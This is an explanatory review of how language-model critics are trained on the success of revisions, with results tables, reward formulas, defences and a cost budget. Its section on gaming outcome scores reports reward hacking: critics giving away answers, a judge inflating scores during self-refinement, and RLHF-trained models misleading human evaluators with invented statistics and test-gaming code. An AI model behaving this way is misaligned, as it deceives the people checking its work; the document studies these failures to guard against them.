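Feedback can make people worse at a task. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from earlier experiments on many kinds of task, in and out of school. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 66th percentile. But more than a third of the effects were negative, and chance variation between experiments couldn't account for this. As with revisions, an average gain can hide many cases of harm. Kluger and DeNisi suggested that feedback works less well when it draws attention to the person instead of the task. Few of these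 experiments resemble a written critique from a language model, so the share of negative effects may be different for such critiques.

Testing feedback on students is slow, and bad feedback may harm them. In *Closing the Loop*, Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) therefore simulated the students. They collected 363 essays from an economics course at the University of Michigan, each with comments from three classmates and the student's revised version. They trained language models on these to revise an essay as a student would, then used GPT-4 to mark the simulated revisions with the course's marking scheme. They also used GPT-4 to rate how well the feedback taught, for example whether it encouraged students to find improvements themselves. They trained their own feedback model, PROF, on feedback that led to good simulated revisions.

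| Source of the feedback | Rating as teaching | Mark for the simulated revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| Small model that imitates classmates' comments | 63.1 | 79.4 |
| PROF, one round of training | 70.6 | 80.0 |
| PROF, three rounds of training | 72.4 | 79.4 |

The model that imitated classmates got the worst rating for teaching quality, but its feedback led to better revisions than GPT-4's. Nair and colleagues suggest that its feedback specified exactly what to change, which helps the draft but leaves students less to work out. Teaching well and improving revisions don't always conflict, since PROF did well on both.

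The differences in marks are too small to trust. GPT-4's marks typically differed from instructors' by about 29 points out of 100 (a mean squared error of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1), which the researchers considered reliable. The best and worst sources in the table differ by only 3 points. Averaging over many essays reduces only the random part of GPT-4's error. The simulated students also followed feedback less closely than real ones. In a hand check of ten essays, real students made an average of 4.5 changes that followed the feedback, while the simulators made between 1.1 and 3.6, depending on the model and its settings. Nair and colleagues warn against using simulations in place of real students.

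Simulating how a student revises, even perfectly, doesn't measure learning, because the simulator starts each essay with the same knowledge and never has to write another one unaided. Suppose a student writes that a higher minimum wage reduces the demand for labour. The textbook answer is that it reduces the *quantity* demanded, because employers hire fewer people at a higher wage even though the demand curve hasn't moved. One tutor writes, "Change 'demand' to 'quantity demanded'." Another asks, "Has the curve moved, or have employers moved along it?" The first comment will almost certainly produce the better draft. The second might leave the draft unchanged if the student can't answer it, but a student who can may avoid the same mistake in an exam question about rent.

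To measure how feedback affects both students' revisions and their learning, a researcher would randomly assign students to each kind of feedback or to none, mark their revisions, and then set a new problem some weeks later without feedback. The later problem has to test the same idea in a different setting, or students could pass by remembering the correction. Scores on that problem might rank the kinds of feedback in the opposite order from the revision scores.

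The same distinction applies to programmers, who have traditionally learned from having their code reviewed. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents agreed that reviewing now feels less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half thought it had become less valuable for learning new ways to code. But 32% said they saw the same mistakes recur across pull requests less often than before AI-assisted coding, while 24% said more often. Programmers may still be learning, or AI may be removing their mistakes before anyone else sees them. To find out, a company could have programmers write code without AI before and after a period of AI review, and compare the change in their code with the change in code by colleagues who had only human reviewers.

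## Training critics on the success of revisions

Developers can also use a revision's score to train the critic that prompted it. Unlike a programmer or a student, a reviser model will act on as many critiques as the developer can pay for. A training program can therefore try several critiques of the same answer and reinforce those that led to higher-scoring revisions.

### The training loop

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple version called CTRL. The critic reads a problem and a draft answer, then writes a group of different critiques. A fixed reviser, which learns nothing during training, revises the draft once for each critique. A checker gives each revision a reward, R, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. As in TAISCORE's training, the program then standardises the rewards within the group to get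 each critique's advantage:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training favours critiques with a positive advantage, while a penalty keeps the critic from drifting too far from its starting point.

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 as the largest number so far, so it wrongly returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. The critic writes four critiques:

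| Critique | Result of the revision | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It returns 0 if every number is negative. Start from the first number." | passes the tests | 1 | +1 |
| "The loop skips the last number." | fails | 0 | −1 |
| "This program is correct." | fails | 0 | −1 |
| "Use the language's built-in maximum function." | passes | 1 | +1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1 and −1. The first and last critiques get equal credit, although the last one does not identify the fault.

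When a draft's revisions all pass or all fail, every critique of that draft gets an advantage of 0, so training concentrates on drafts where some critiques led to successful revisions and others didn't.

### Rewards from references and tests

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this approach, trained a small critic to help GPT-3 plan everyday activities, summarise texts and alphabetise words. The critic's reward depended on how closely the wording of the revised output matched a reference output. For plans and summaries, the reward was an average of three ROUGE scores. For word lists, the number of edits needed to correct the list was divided by the length of the revised or reference list, whichever was longer, and the result was subtracted from 1. A list missing one of its four words would score 0.75.

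In an experiment with models that are now long obsolete, GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly on its first attempt. Accuracy fell to 38.9% after critiques from a critic that had only imitated examples, which contained artificial errors unlike the ones GPT-3 made. Training the critic on the success of revisions raised accuracy to 66.1%, but just telling GPT-3 to "Improve the answer" gave 65.9%. Most of the benefit of that training therefore came from undoing the harm of the imitation stage.

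Xie and colleagues used unit tests as the checker, which removes the need for a reference output. Their critic and reviser both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The critic first learned to imitate critiques that the model had written after seeing test results, though the critic itself was not shown those results. It then went through the training loop. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the reviser's first drafts solved 7.9% of the problems. The fix and break rates below come from the paper's figures, which give fixes and breaks as shares of all problems.

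| Critic | Fix rate | Break rate | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5% | 23% | 8.4% |
| After imitation | 3.8% | 38% | 8.4% |
| After imitation and the training loop | 5.1% | 11% | 11.8% |

CodeContests has 165 test problems, so each break rate rests on only about 13 correct drafts, although the figures average five runs.

The loop hardly improved the critic's verdicts. Imitation had raised their accuracy (measured by F1) from 61.2 to 68.6, and the loop added only half a point, so the gains must have come mainly from better advice. Revisions also resembled the drafts less than they did with the untrained critic, which suggests that the trained critic more often recommended a different approach. As a side effect, the code became slower. On another test set, LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the first drafts.

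### Rewards from preferences

For tasks without tests, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, scored critiques using preferences between answers. They collected four critiques of each answer and five revisions for each critique. A judge model compared each revision with the original answer twice, once in each order. A critique's utility was its average score over the ten comparisons, with 1 for a preferred revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

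They compared this method with training on the same judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. With LLaMA-3-8B as the critic, the average utility measured by GPT-4's comparisons was 84.3 out of 100 after training on revisions, 72.9 after training on critique preferences and 75.8 with no training. For the other four critics, training on revisions scored 4.6 to 8.8 points higher than training on critique preferences.

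The two methods used different training algorithms, and scoring revisions required many more judgements. But the revision-based method still did better when the researchers used only two critiques per answer and one revision per critique.

The evaluation on school mathematics compared final answers with an answer key, so the results don't depend on a judge's taste. The revisers got 54.4% right without a critique, 58.1% with the untrained critic, 60.8% with the critic trained on critique preferences and 71.0% with the critic trained on revisions. The last critic's attributable gain was therefore 16.6 points, though some of it may come from critiques that revealed the answer.

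People's opinions of the critiques were a poor guide to the quality of the revisions. When evaluators compared critiques, the critic trained on revisions led the one trained on critique preferences by only 8.5 percentage points, but it led the much larger LLaMA-3-70B by 50.5. When they compared the resulting revisions, it led the two by almost the same amount, 20.5 and 19.5 points. The critic trained on critique preferences had learned to write critiques that people liked, but they didn't produce better revisions than the other critics' did.

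*MultiCritique* uses revisions to filter training data instead of rewarding the critic directly. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose the better of two critiques. For each critique, four small models then revised the answer eight times each. The researchers kept the pair only if the 32 revisions based on the preferred critique scored higher on average than those based on the other. They trained a reward model on the remaining pairs and used it to train the critic.

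After imitation training, GPT-4 rated the critic's feedback 5.71 out of 10. Further training raised this to 6.07 with the filter but lowered it to 4.84 without it. Yet revisers' accuracy on mathematics and programming barely changed, from 19.33% after imitation training to 19.26% after the filtered training. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the instability of the measure. Another explanation is that the reward model still scored the critiques, so the critic learned to write ones that scored well, whether or not they helped.

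### Why revision rewards teach poor verdicts

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics on school mathematics with three different rewards, each based on the revised answer. The first gave 1 for a right revision, and the second subtracted the draft's score from the revision's score. Both made the critic too cautious, so revision changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but fixed few additional wrong answers. The third gave 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. It made the critic too aggressive, so revision fixed more wrong answers but still spoiled many right ones. With every reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

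Xi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rewards depend on the reviser's answer and ignore the verdict. A simple example shows how a critic could score well without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are right, and that finding fault with a draft fixes 20% of the wrong ones and breaks 20% of the right ones. The total rewards would be:

| What the critic does | 1 for any right revision | 1 for a repair, 0.2 for keeping a right answer |
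|---|---|---|
| Approves every draft | 60 | 12 |
| Finds fault with every draft | 56 | 17.6 |
| Finds fault only with wrong drafts | 68 | 20 |

A critic that can't tell the drafts apart does best by approving everything under the first reward and by criticising everything under the second. It would earn more reward if it learned to tell them apart, but the difference is small, and the reviser's successes and failures may obscure it.

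*Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns rewards only for correct verdicts. In the second, it earns a reward of 1 for a correct revision plus a smaller reward for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Qwen2.5-7B as both critic and reviser. The reviser's first answers were correct 45.7% of the time.

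| Critic's training | Correct verdicts | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 67.6% | 51.8% |
| Repeated imitation of its own successful critiques | 69.7% | 54.1% |
| CTRL's revision reward | 71.4% | 53.9% |
| Two stages | 85.2% | 58.4% |

Rewarding verdicts at all seems to matter more than the order of the stages. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, training a critic with CTRL's reward led to correct verdicts on 69.3% of MATH drafts. Using only the second stage, which rewards both revisions and verdicts, raised this to 79.7%, and adding the first stage raised it to 82.8%. The first stage also added one point to the accuracy of the revised answers.

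Meng and colleagues used the same training order for *WebLoop*, the web-page system they released in October 2026. A program operates each revised page in a browser and checks whether it meets the requirements, while the critic receives only the page's code and the list of requirements. For the first 15 training updates, the critic's reward is the share of failed requirements it identifies, plus the share of satisfied ones it approves, minus 1. This verdict score is 0 if the critic approves everything or rejects everything. After that, the reward is the average gain in the page's test score over three revisions, plus 0.2 times the verdict score.

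The researchers compared this schedule with three simpler rewards. Each cell gives the score of the first version, then the score after revision.

| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
| Revision gains only | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |

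The staged reward produced the best finished pages. As in the comparison with the no-critique system, its lead came mainly from better first versions, which critic training can affect because the same model writes and critiques the pages. Revision raised scores most, by 3.7 and 11.9 points, when the critic earned rewards only for revision gains, though those first versions also left the most to fix.

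### Working with other revisers

A critic trained to help one reviser may not help another. Xie and colleagues tested this by giving their critic's advice to GPT-4o, a model that is better at programming than the one the critic had trained with. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ (basic tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first drafts) | 20.6 | 32.3 | 77.7 |
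| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.2 | 35.4 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o itself | 21.0 | 34.8 | 77.4 |
| Trained with CTRL | 23.0 | 33.4 | 77.8 |

The trained critic helped the stronger model most on CodeContests, but on LiveCodeBench it did worse than the untrained critic. It averaged 44.8% over the three sets, compared with 44.1% for the untrained critic, so the evidence for transfer is weak.

Xi and colleagues paired their 7-billion-parameter critic with a reviser ten times its size, Qwen2.5-72B. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points (six questions) on a 500-question version of MATH and by 2.1 points on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions in science and finance. The critic trained by imitation raised accuracy by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

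The gain was larger with another reviser, a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, but this result is less convincing. The model's TheoremQA accuracy rose from 21.6% to 30.4% when it revised its answers using the two-stage critic's advice. But it rose to 29.8% with the imitation-trained critic, even though only 24% of that critic's verdicts were correct, about the same as if the critic had approved every answer. Most of the improvement probably came from having a second attempt, but the experiment did not measure this by testing revision without a critique.

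Yu and colleagues did include that control. They tested their critics with LLaMA-3-70B, a larger reviser not used in training. Compared with revision without a critique, critiques from the critics trained on revisions led to better answers, while critiques from those trained on critique preferences led to worse ones.

A critic's training can also fail to transfer to a new reviser. Kim and colleagues found that critics trained for smaller revisers helped Qwen3-8B less than an untrained critic did. Their tasks were mostly writing, where the best advice may depend more on the reviser's abilities than it does in fixing a bug.

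In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li and colleagues train the critic and the reviser together so that the critic's feedback stays useful as the reviser changes. Across four tests of AI agents, including online shopping and household tasks, a small model averaged 77.9 with this method and 70.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning. This comparison does not separate the benefit of having a critic from the benefit of updating it.

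Their reward also gives extra weight to improving work that is already good. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 can earn about twelve times the reward of raising it from 0.10 to 0.15. But the critiques in each group all respond to the same first attempt, so dividing by the group's standard deviation, as CTRL does, would cancel most of that extra weight.

### Breaking right answers

Training a critic on revisions doesn't necessarily make it break more right answers. Xie and colleagues tested two revisers on three sets of programming problems, and the trained critic had a lower break rate than the untrained one in five of the six combinations. The difference grew with repeated revision. After five rounds on CodeContests with the original reviser, the break rate was 31% with the untrained critic and 11% with the trained one. Imitation raised the one-round break rate from 23% to 38%, and the training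 loop then brought it down.

Even the lower rate could be harmful on easier problems. A critic that fixes 5.1% of wrong answers and breaks 11% of right ones lowers accuracy when more than about a third of first drafts are right. Accuracy didn't fall on MBPP+, where 78% of first drafts were right, because the break rate there was only 1.8%.

The choice of reward still matters, as Xi and colleagues' third version shows. If the reward for repairing a wrong answer is five times the reward for keeping a right one, a critic can increase its total reward by giving advice that breaks more answers than it fixes. A developer who wants the highest overall accuracy should weight both outcomes equally.

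### Comparisons with imitation

*RL4F*, *CTRL* and *Critique-RL* each compared outcome training with imitation, using the same base critic and reviser. Outcome training produced better revisions in all three. But every critic trained on outcomes had first been trained by imitation, so the comparisons show only that outcome training can improve such a critic, not that it would do so more than the same effort put into further imitation.

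Repeated imitation, which Xi and colleagues tested, is a more demanding comparison for CTRL because it also continues training after the first imitation stage. CTRL's reward led to more accurate revisions than repeated imitation in four of six comparisons, across two model sizes and three sets of mathematics problems. However, repeated imitation isn't purely reference-based, because the critic imitates only critiques that led to right answers.

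The quality of the critiques used for imitation also limits these results. Language models wrote the critiques in *CTRL* and *Critique-RL*, and only *RL4F* used human critiques, for its plans and summaries. On summaries, outcome training raised the ROUGE-L score of the revisions from 50.7 to 52.6, but ROUGE-L was also part of the reward.

*MultiCritique* improved GPT-4's ratings after the imitation stage but didn't raise the revisers' pass rate. Its final reward came from a model that scored critiques. Meng and colleagues didn't compare *WebLoop* with a critic trained by imitation. Yu and colleagues didn't train an imitation critic under equal conditions either, but two of their starting critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, had already learned from GPT-4's critiques. Training on revisions raised these critics' utility scores from 69.7 and 63.6 to 78.8 each.

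## How outcome scores are gamed

Training a critic by rewarding successful revisions reinforces every critique that leads to one, including critiques that give away the answer or exploit a careless checker. The same problem can arise without training, because a developer who tries twenty critics and keeps the highest-scoring one also favors critics that benefit from errors in the scoring.

### Giving away the answer

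A critic can most easily get a right revision by telling the reviser the answer, but the score then measures how well the critic solves problems. A side experiment by Tang and colleagues fits this pattern. When every supplied answer was wrong, LLaMA-3.1-70B corrected 85.3% of the school mathematics problems and 18.7% of the olympiad problems. The eight datasets ranked in almost the same order by its correction rate as by its accuracy when it answered directly (rank correlation 0.93). This doesn't prove that the model made corrections by solving the problems itself, because errors in harder problems are also harder to find.

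Tutoring provides clearer evidence. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor a simulated student, which was another language model. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again several times:

reward = share of attempts that were right − λ × (1 if a judge model objected, otherwise 0)

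The judge objected if the tutor gave away the solution or was otherwise unhelpful. A different model then counted how often each trained tutor gave away solutions to new problems.

| Tutor | Student's improvement (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
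| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution. With a penalty (λ = 1.25), the tutor kept four fifths of the improvement and gave away solutions a sixth as often, so most of the gain didn't depend on stating the solution outright. Some of it may still have come from very heavy hints.

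How much leakage an evaluator finds depends on how leakage is defined. The filter in *Feedback Friction* caught only exact matches and left intermediate steps visible. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes a similar filter that masks or cuts any passage revealing the answer. The judge model in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) also checks for equivalent values and expressions. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) has the broadest definition, which includes giving the decisive calculation or narrowing the search so far that the learner no longer works out the key step.

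Applied to the notebook problem, where the right change is $14, these rules would give different results:

| Comment | Exact match | Equivalent expression | Decisive calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She gets $14." | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| "She gets 50 − 36." | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| "48 minus 12 is 36, not 38." | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| "Check the subtraction in step 3." | allowed | allowed | allowed |

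The third comment is the main point of the expert's critique. Blocking it makes sense if a student is supposed to find the error, but not if the shop just needs to give Mira the right change.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them. To discourage leakage, it subtracts a penalty from the reward if the rewrite, whatever its wording, makes the answer much more predictable to a judge model. It measures this with perplexity, which for a one-word answer is 1 divided by the probability the judge gives it. If that probability rises from 10% to 80%, perplexity falls from 10 to 1.25. For critiques, this penalty would need a generous threshold, because a good hint also makes the right answer more predictable.

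Leaked answers can also change a study's conclusions. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) compares how accurately learners revised their work after different kinds of feedback. Two of the five statistically significant differences lost significance when the researchers removed feedback that leaked the answer, possibly in part because the sample was smaller.

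### Pleasing a weak checker

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training against an answer key teaches models to guess an answer and then verify it instead of deriving it, but doesn't test the idea.

Pan, He and colleagues found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) that a judge model's scores can be even easier to inflate. They took 23 college application essays written by people and had GPT-3.5 play both judge and author. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Three people then marked each version using the same criteria, and no marker saw two versions from the same series.

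The judge and the human markers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the human markers agreed that the essays kept improving. Nobody had trained either model on these scores, so the gap arose within the conversation.

A fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the judge and author saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Sharing a history therefore seems to matter more than sharing a model, although 23 essays is a small sample and the researchers never used different models as judge and author.

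GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human markers also found that its later essays improved. Both models are long out of date, but any judge that reads the whole exchange before scoring a revision, as TAISCORE's does, still runs the same risk.

### More convincing, no more correct

Human checkers can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the models' work before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the programming task, people had ten minutes to judge the model's program and could run it.

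| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotation. Their programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running tests, and the programs were good at passing the tests people wrote. On one problem, a trained model's program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, although that model's programs typically failed an evaluator's first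 test.

The programming reward was easy to game because a program earned full marks by passing the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose it because people in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, using an average of 2.4 simple tests each. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

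These experiments trained the models that wrote the answers, not critics, but a critic rewarded when people approve of the revision has the same incentive. For example, "Support this claim with a figure" is good advice if the reviser has a figure, but it may raise approval even if the reviser makes one up.

### Leaving out the serious faults

Kim and colleagues warn that feedback can be easy to follow but concern only minor problems. Suppose an essay has an unsupported central claim and a clumsy opening. Repairing the claim would add 10 points, but the reviser succeeds only 10% of the time, so criticising the claim gains 1 point on average. Repairing the opening would add 2 points, and the reviser succeeds 90% of the time, so criticising the opening gains 1.8 points on average. If the reviser can deal with only one comment at a time, training will favour the comment about the opening.

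This may be the best advice for that reviser. But an editor deciding whether to publish the essay needs to know about the claim, and a critic trained this way may not mention it. Counts of resolved comments are similarly biased towards easy fixes.

Some direct evidence suggests that training removes help whose benefits the score doesn't measure. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) rewarded tutors for a simulated student's success on one further problem right after the conversation. The largest tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, although the reward didn't score this directly. But gradually withdrawing help, for example by setting independent work, pays off only over several problems, and the tutor stopped doing it.

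Wen and colleagues saw something similar when models wrote programs. After training, the models made fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, but their programs were hardly more correct.

None of this measures how often trained critics omit serious faults. An evaluator could measure this by planting one serious and one trivial fault in each draft and comparing how often the critic reports each, before and after training.

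*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports finding no gaming in a model that learned to criticise its own reasoning as it went along. The model marked 23% of its steps as wrong, so it hadn't learned to approve everything, and this rate was close to the 19.1% that were wrong according to the researchers' automatic labels. But the similar rates don't show that the model picked the right steps or caught the serious errors.

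### When more optimisation makes things worse

A flawed score can still be useful if the developer stops optimising against it in time. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where that stopping point lies. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers against a small model while tracking the large model's score as the measure of true quality.

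They found that true quality depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the starting model's quality set at 0:

quality with best-of-N = d(a − b d)

quality with reinforcement learning = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. In the best-of-N formula, a measures how fast quality rises at first, and b measures how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, where log is the natural logarithm.

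The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, so d = a/(2b) and the quality there is a²/(4b). With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where quality is 1:

| Answers to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's own score increases with each row of this table, so a developer watching only that score would see no reason to stop at 147.

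For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d and the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). This formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The two methods' values of d aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same improvement. Penalising that movement worked like stopping early and gave no better quality at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

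*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

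√min(log M, K)

Once the amount of optimisation, K, passes about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation can't be expected to help and may do harm. More data raises this limit very slowly. Doubling the achievable gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this square-root rule explained 95–99% of the variation in the best quality reached. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fit about as well. The experiments involved choosing or reweighting existing answers, not training a policy.

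A critic trained on a judge's scores is also optimized for an imperfect measure, so its usefulness may rise and then fall in the same way. To find the peak, its developer would have to regularly check the critic against a better measure that is not used in training.

### Gaming a reference

Reference-based scores are just as easy to game. The simplest way is to write more. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall, their model learned to add more points to its critiques. Recall of all the points in a human critique was therefore a poor measure to train on, although it was the most accurate one they tried with Gemini 2.5 Pro for grading an untrained model's critiques, matching 46 of their 49 hand labels.

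Wen and colleagues cite two older examples. A model trained to raise its ROUGE score wrote barely readable summaries. Another, trained with a reward model built from users' votes on answers, wrote longer and worse answers. The 2024 study of training methods that don't use a reward model found that correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

If a judge model compares the critique with the reference, the critic can also learn the judge's preferences. The risk is greatest when a model from the judge's family wrote the references, as in *CriticEval* and *R-Align*. This can happen even when people like the critiques. Yu and colleagues trained one critic on a judge's preferences and another on outcomes. People liked the first critic's critiques, but those critiques led to worse revisions than the second critic's did.

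### Defences

The two kinds of score have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. A critique that only says "The answer is $14" scores well on revision but badly against a list of key points, while a long list of vague complaints may match the key points without leading to a good revision. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a check against written criteria. A critic could still satisfy both by giving the answer along with a plausible diagnosis.

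**Withholding the answer.** Keeping the answer key from the critic doesn't stop a capable critic from solving the problem. Macina and colleagues therefore changed what their test rewards. After the conversation, the student tries a variant of the problem with different numbers or a new story, and it can see its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's. If p is the student's success rate, the gain is:

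(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

A student who goes from 20% to 60% gains half of the possible improvement. Giving away the original answer no longer directly raises the score, but tutors trained on this gain alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, because nothing in training discouraged it. The researchers had to add a fixed penalty for giving away the solution or saying anything false. The test also has a loophole, because a student that has repeated the tutor's method in its own words can still see the method.

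**Hidden tests.** Running the revised program, as Xie and colleagues do, is harder to exploit than asking a judge whether it looks right. Holding some tests out of training adds protection only if they differ from the training tests. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed evaluators' tests that had not been used in training, because people tended to write the same kind of simple tests.

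Pan and colleagues' fresh judge shows the value of an evaluator that hasn't followed the conversation. Macina and colleagues went further, testing their tutors with a judge and a simulated student that weren't used in training. But a separate evaluator may have the same weaknesses as the original, as Wen and colleagues' human evaluators did. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a more active method, in which a model looks for serious flaws that appear in the higher-scoring answers but not in the lower-scoring ones, and adds them to a list of faults to penalise. This method can't detect a flaw that all the answers share.

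**Penalties for broken answers.** If the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, a reviser that abandons a right answer scores the same as one that never had it. *ReCrit* (2026) therefore gives separate rewards for the four possible results: fixed, kept right, broken, and still wrong.

Such a penalty can disappear in training if the program standardises the rewards for critiques of the same draft, as CTRL does. Suppose the draft is right, three critiques leave it alone and get a reward of 1, and one breaks it and gets 0. The first three then have an advantage of 0.58 each, and the last has −1.73. These advantages stay the same if the reward for breaking the answer is −4 instead of 0. The penalty has an effect only if the program compares results from different drafts, as *ReCrit* does, or doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

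RM-NLHF gives a reward model a bonus for a sound critique only when its verdict is right, because Wang and colleagues found that the critique behind a wrong verdict was almost always flawed too. This stops the model from earning credit for reasons that sound good but lead to the wrong choice. A lucky guess still earns the reward for a right verdict, which is always at least as large as the bonus.

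## What each test costs

Hidden tests and separate judges add to the cost of an evaluation, so developers may be tempted to skip them and use a cheaper score. Revision tests with short revisions are cheap at late-2026 prices, and can cost far less than writing the references needed for a comparison.

### A price for each method

Model companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The budget below uses Sol as critic, judge and reviser. It assumes 1,500 tokens for a draft or revision and 500 each for the task, a critique, a reference critique and a judge's response. Critiquing 1,000 drafts would cost $9, and the table shows the extra cost of scoring the critiques.

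| Method | Model calls | People's time | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with references | 0 | none | under $1 | seconds |
| Judge with references | 1,000 | none | $11 | minutes |
| Revision and a program as checker | 1,000 | none | $20 | minutes |
| Revision and a judge as checker | 2,000 | none | $29 | minutes |
| Training one policy | 102,400 | none | $1,536 | a day |
| Revision and ratings from people | 1,000 | 70 hours | $3,020 | days |

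The first two rows exclude the cost of writing the references. The policy row assumes that a generative reward model scores 512 answers in each of 200 training updates and the developer rents 32 GPUs (the chips that train and run models) for a day at $2 an hour each.

The last row uses rates from *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, by Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026). They paid 100 finance and business professionals $15 each to rate three versions of five business briefs. Each set of three ratings cost $3 and took about four minutes. The trial ran for five days.

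These figures depend heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sol, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, while GPT-6.2 Astra and the model in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* cost four times as much as Sol. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible Sol requests that can wait up to eight hours. Long tasks cost much more. If Astra wrote 50,000 tokens to repair a large program, each revision would cost $2, plus the cost of reading the code.

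### Why outcome scores need more drafts

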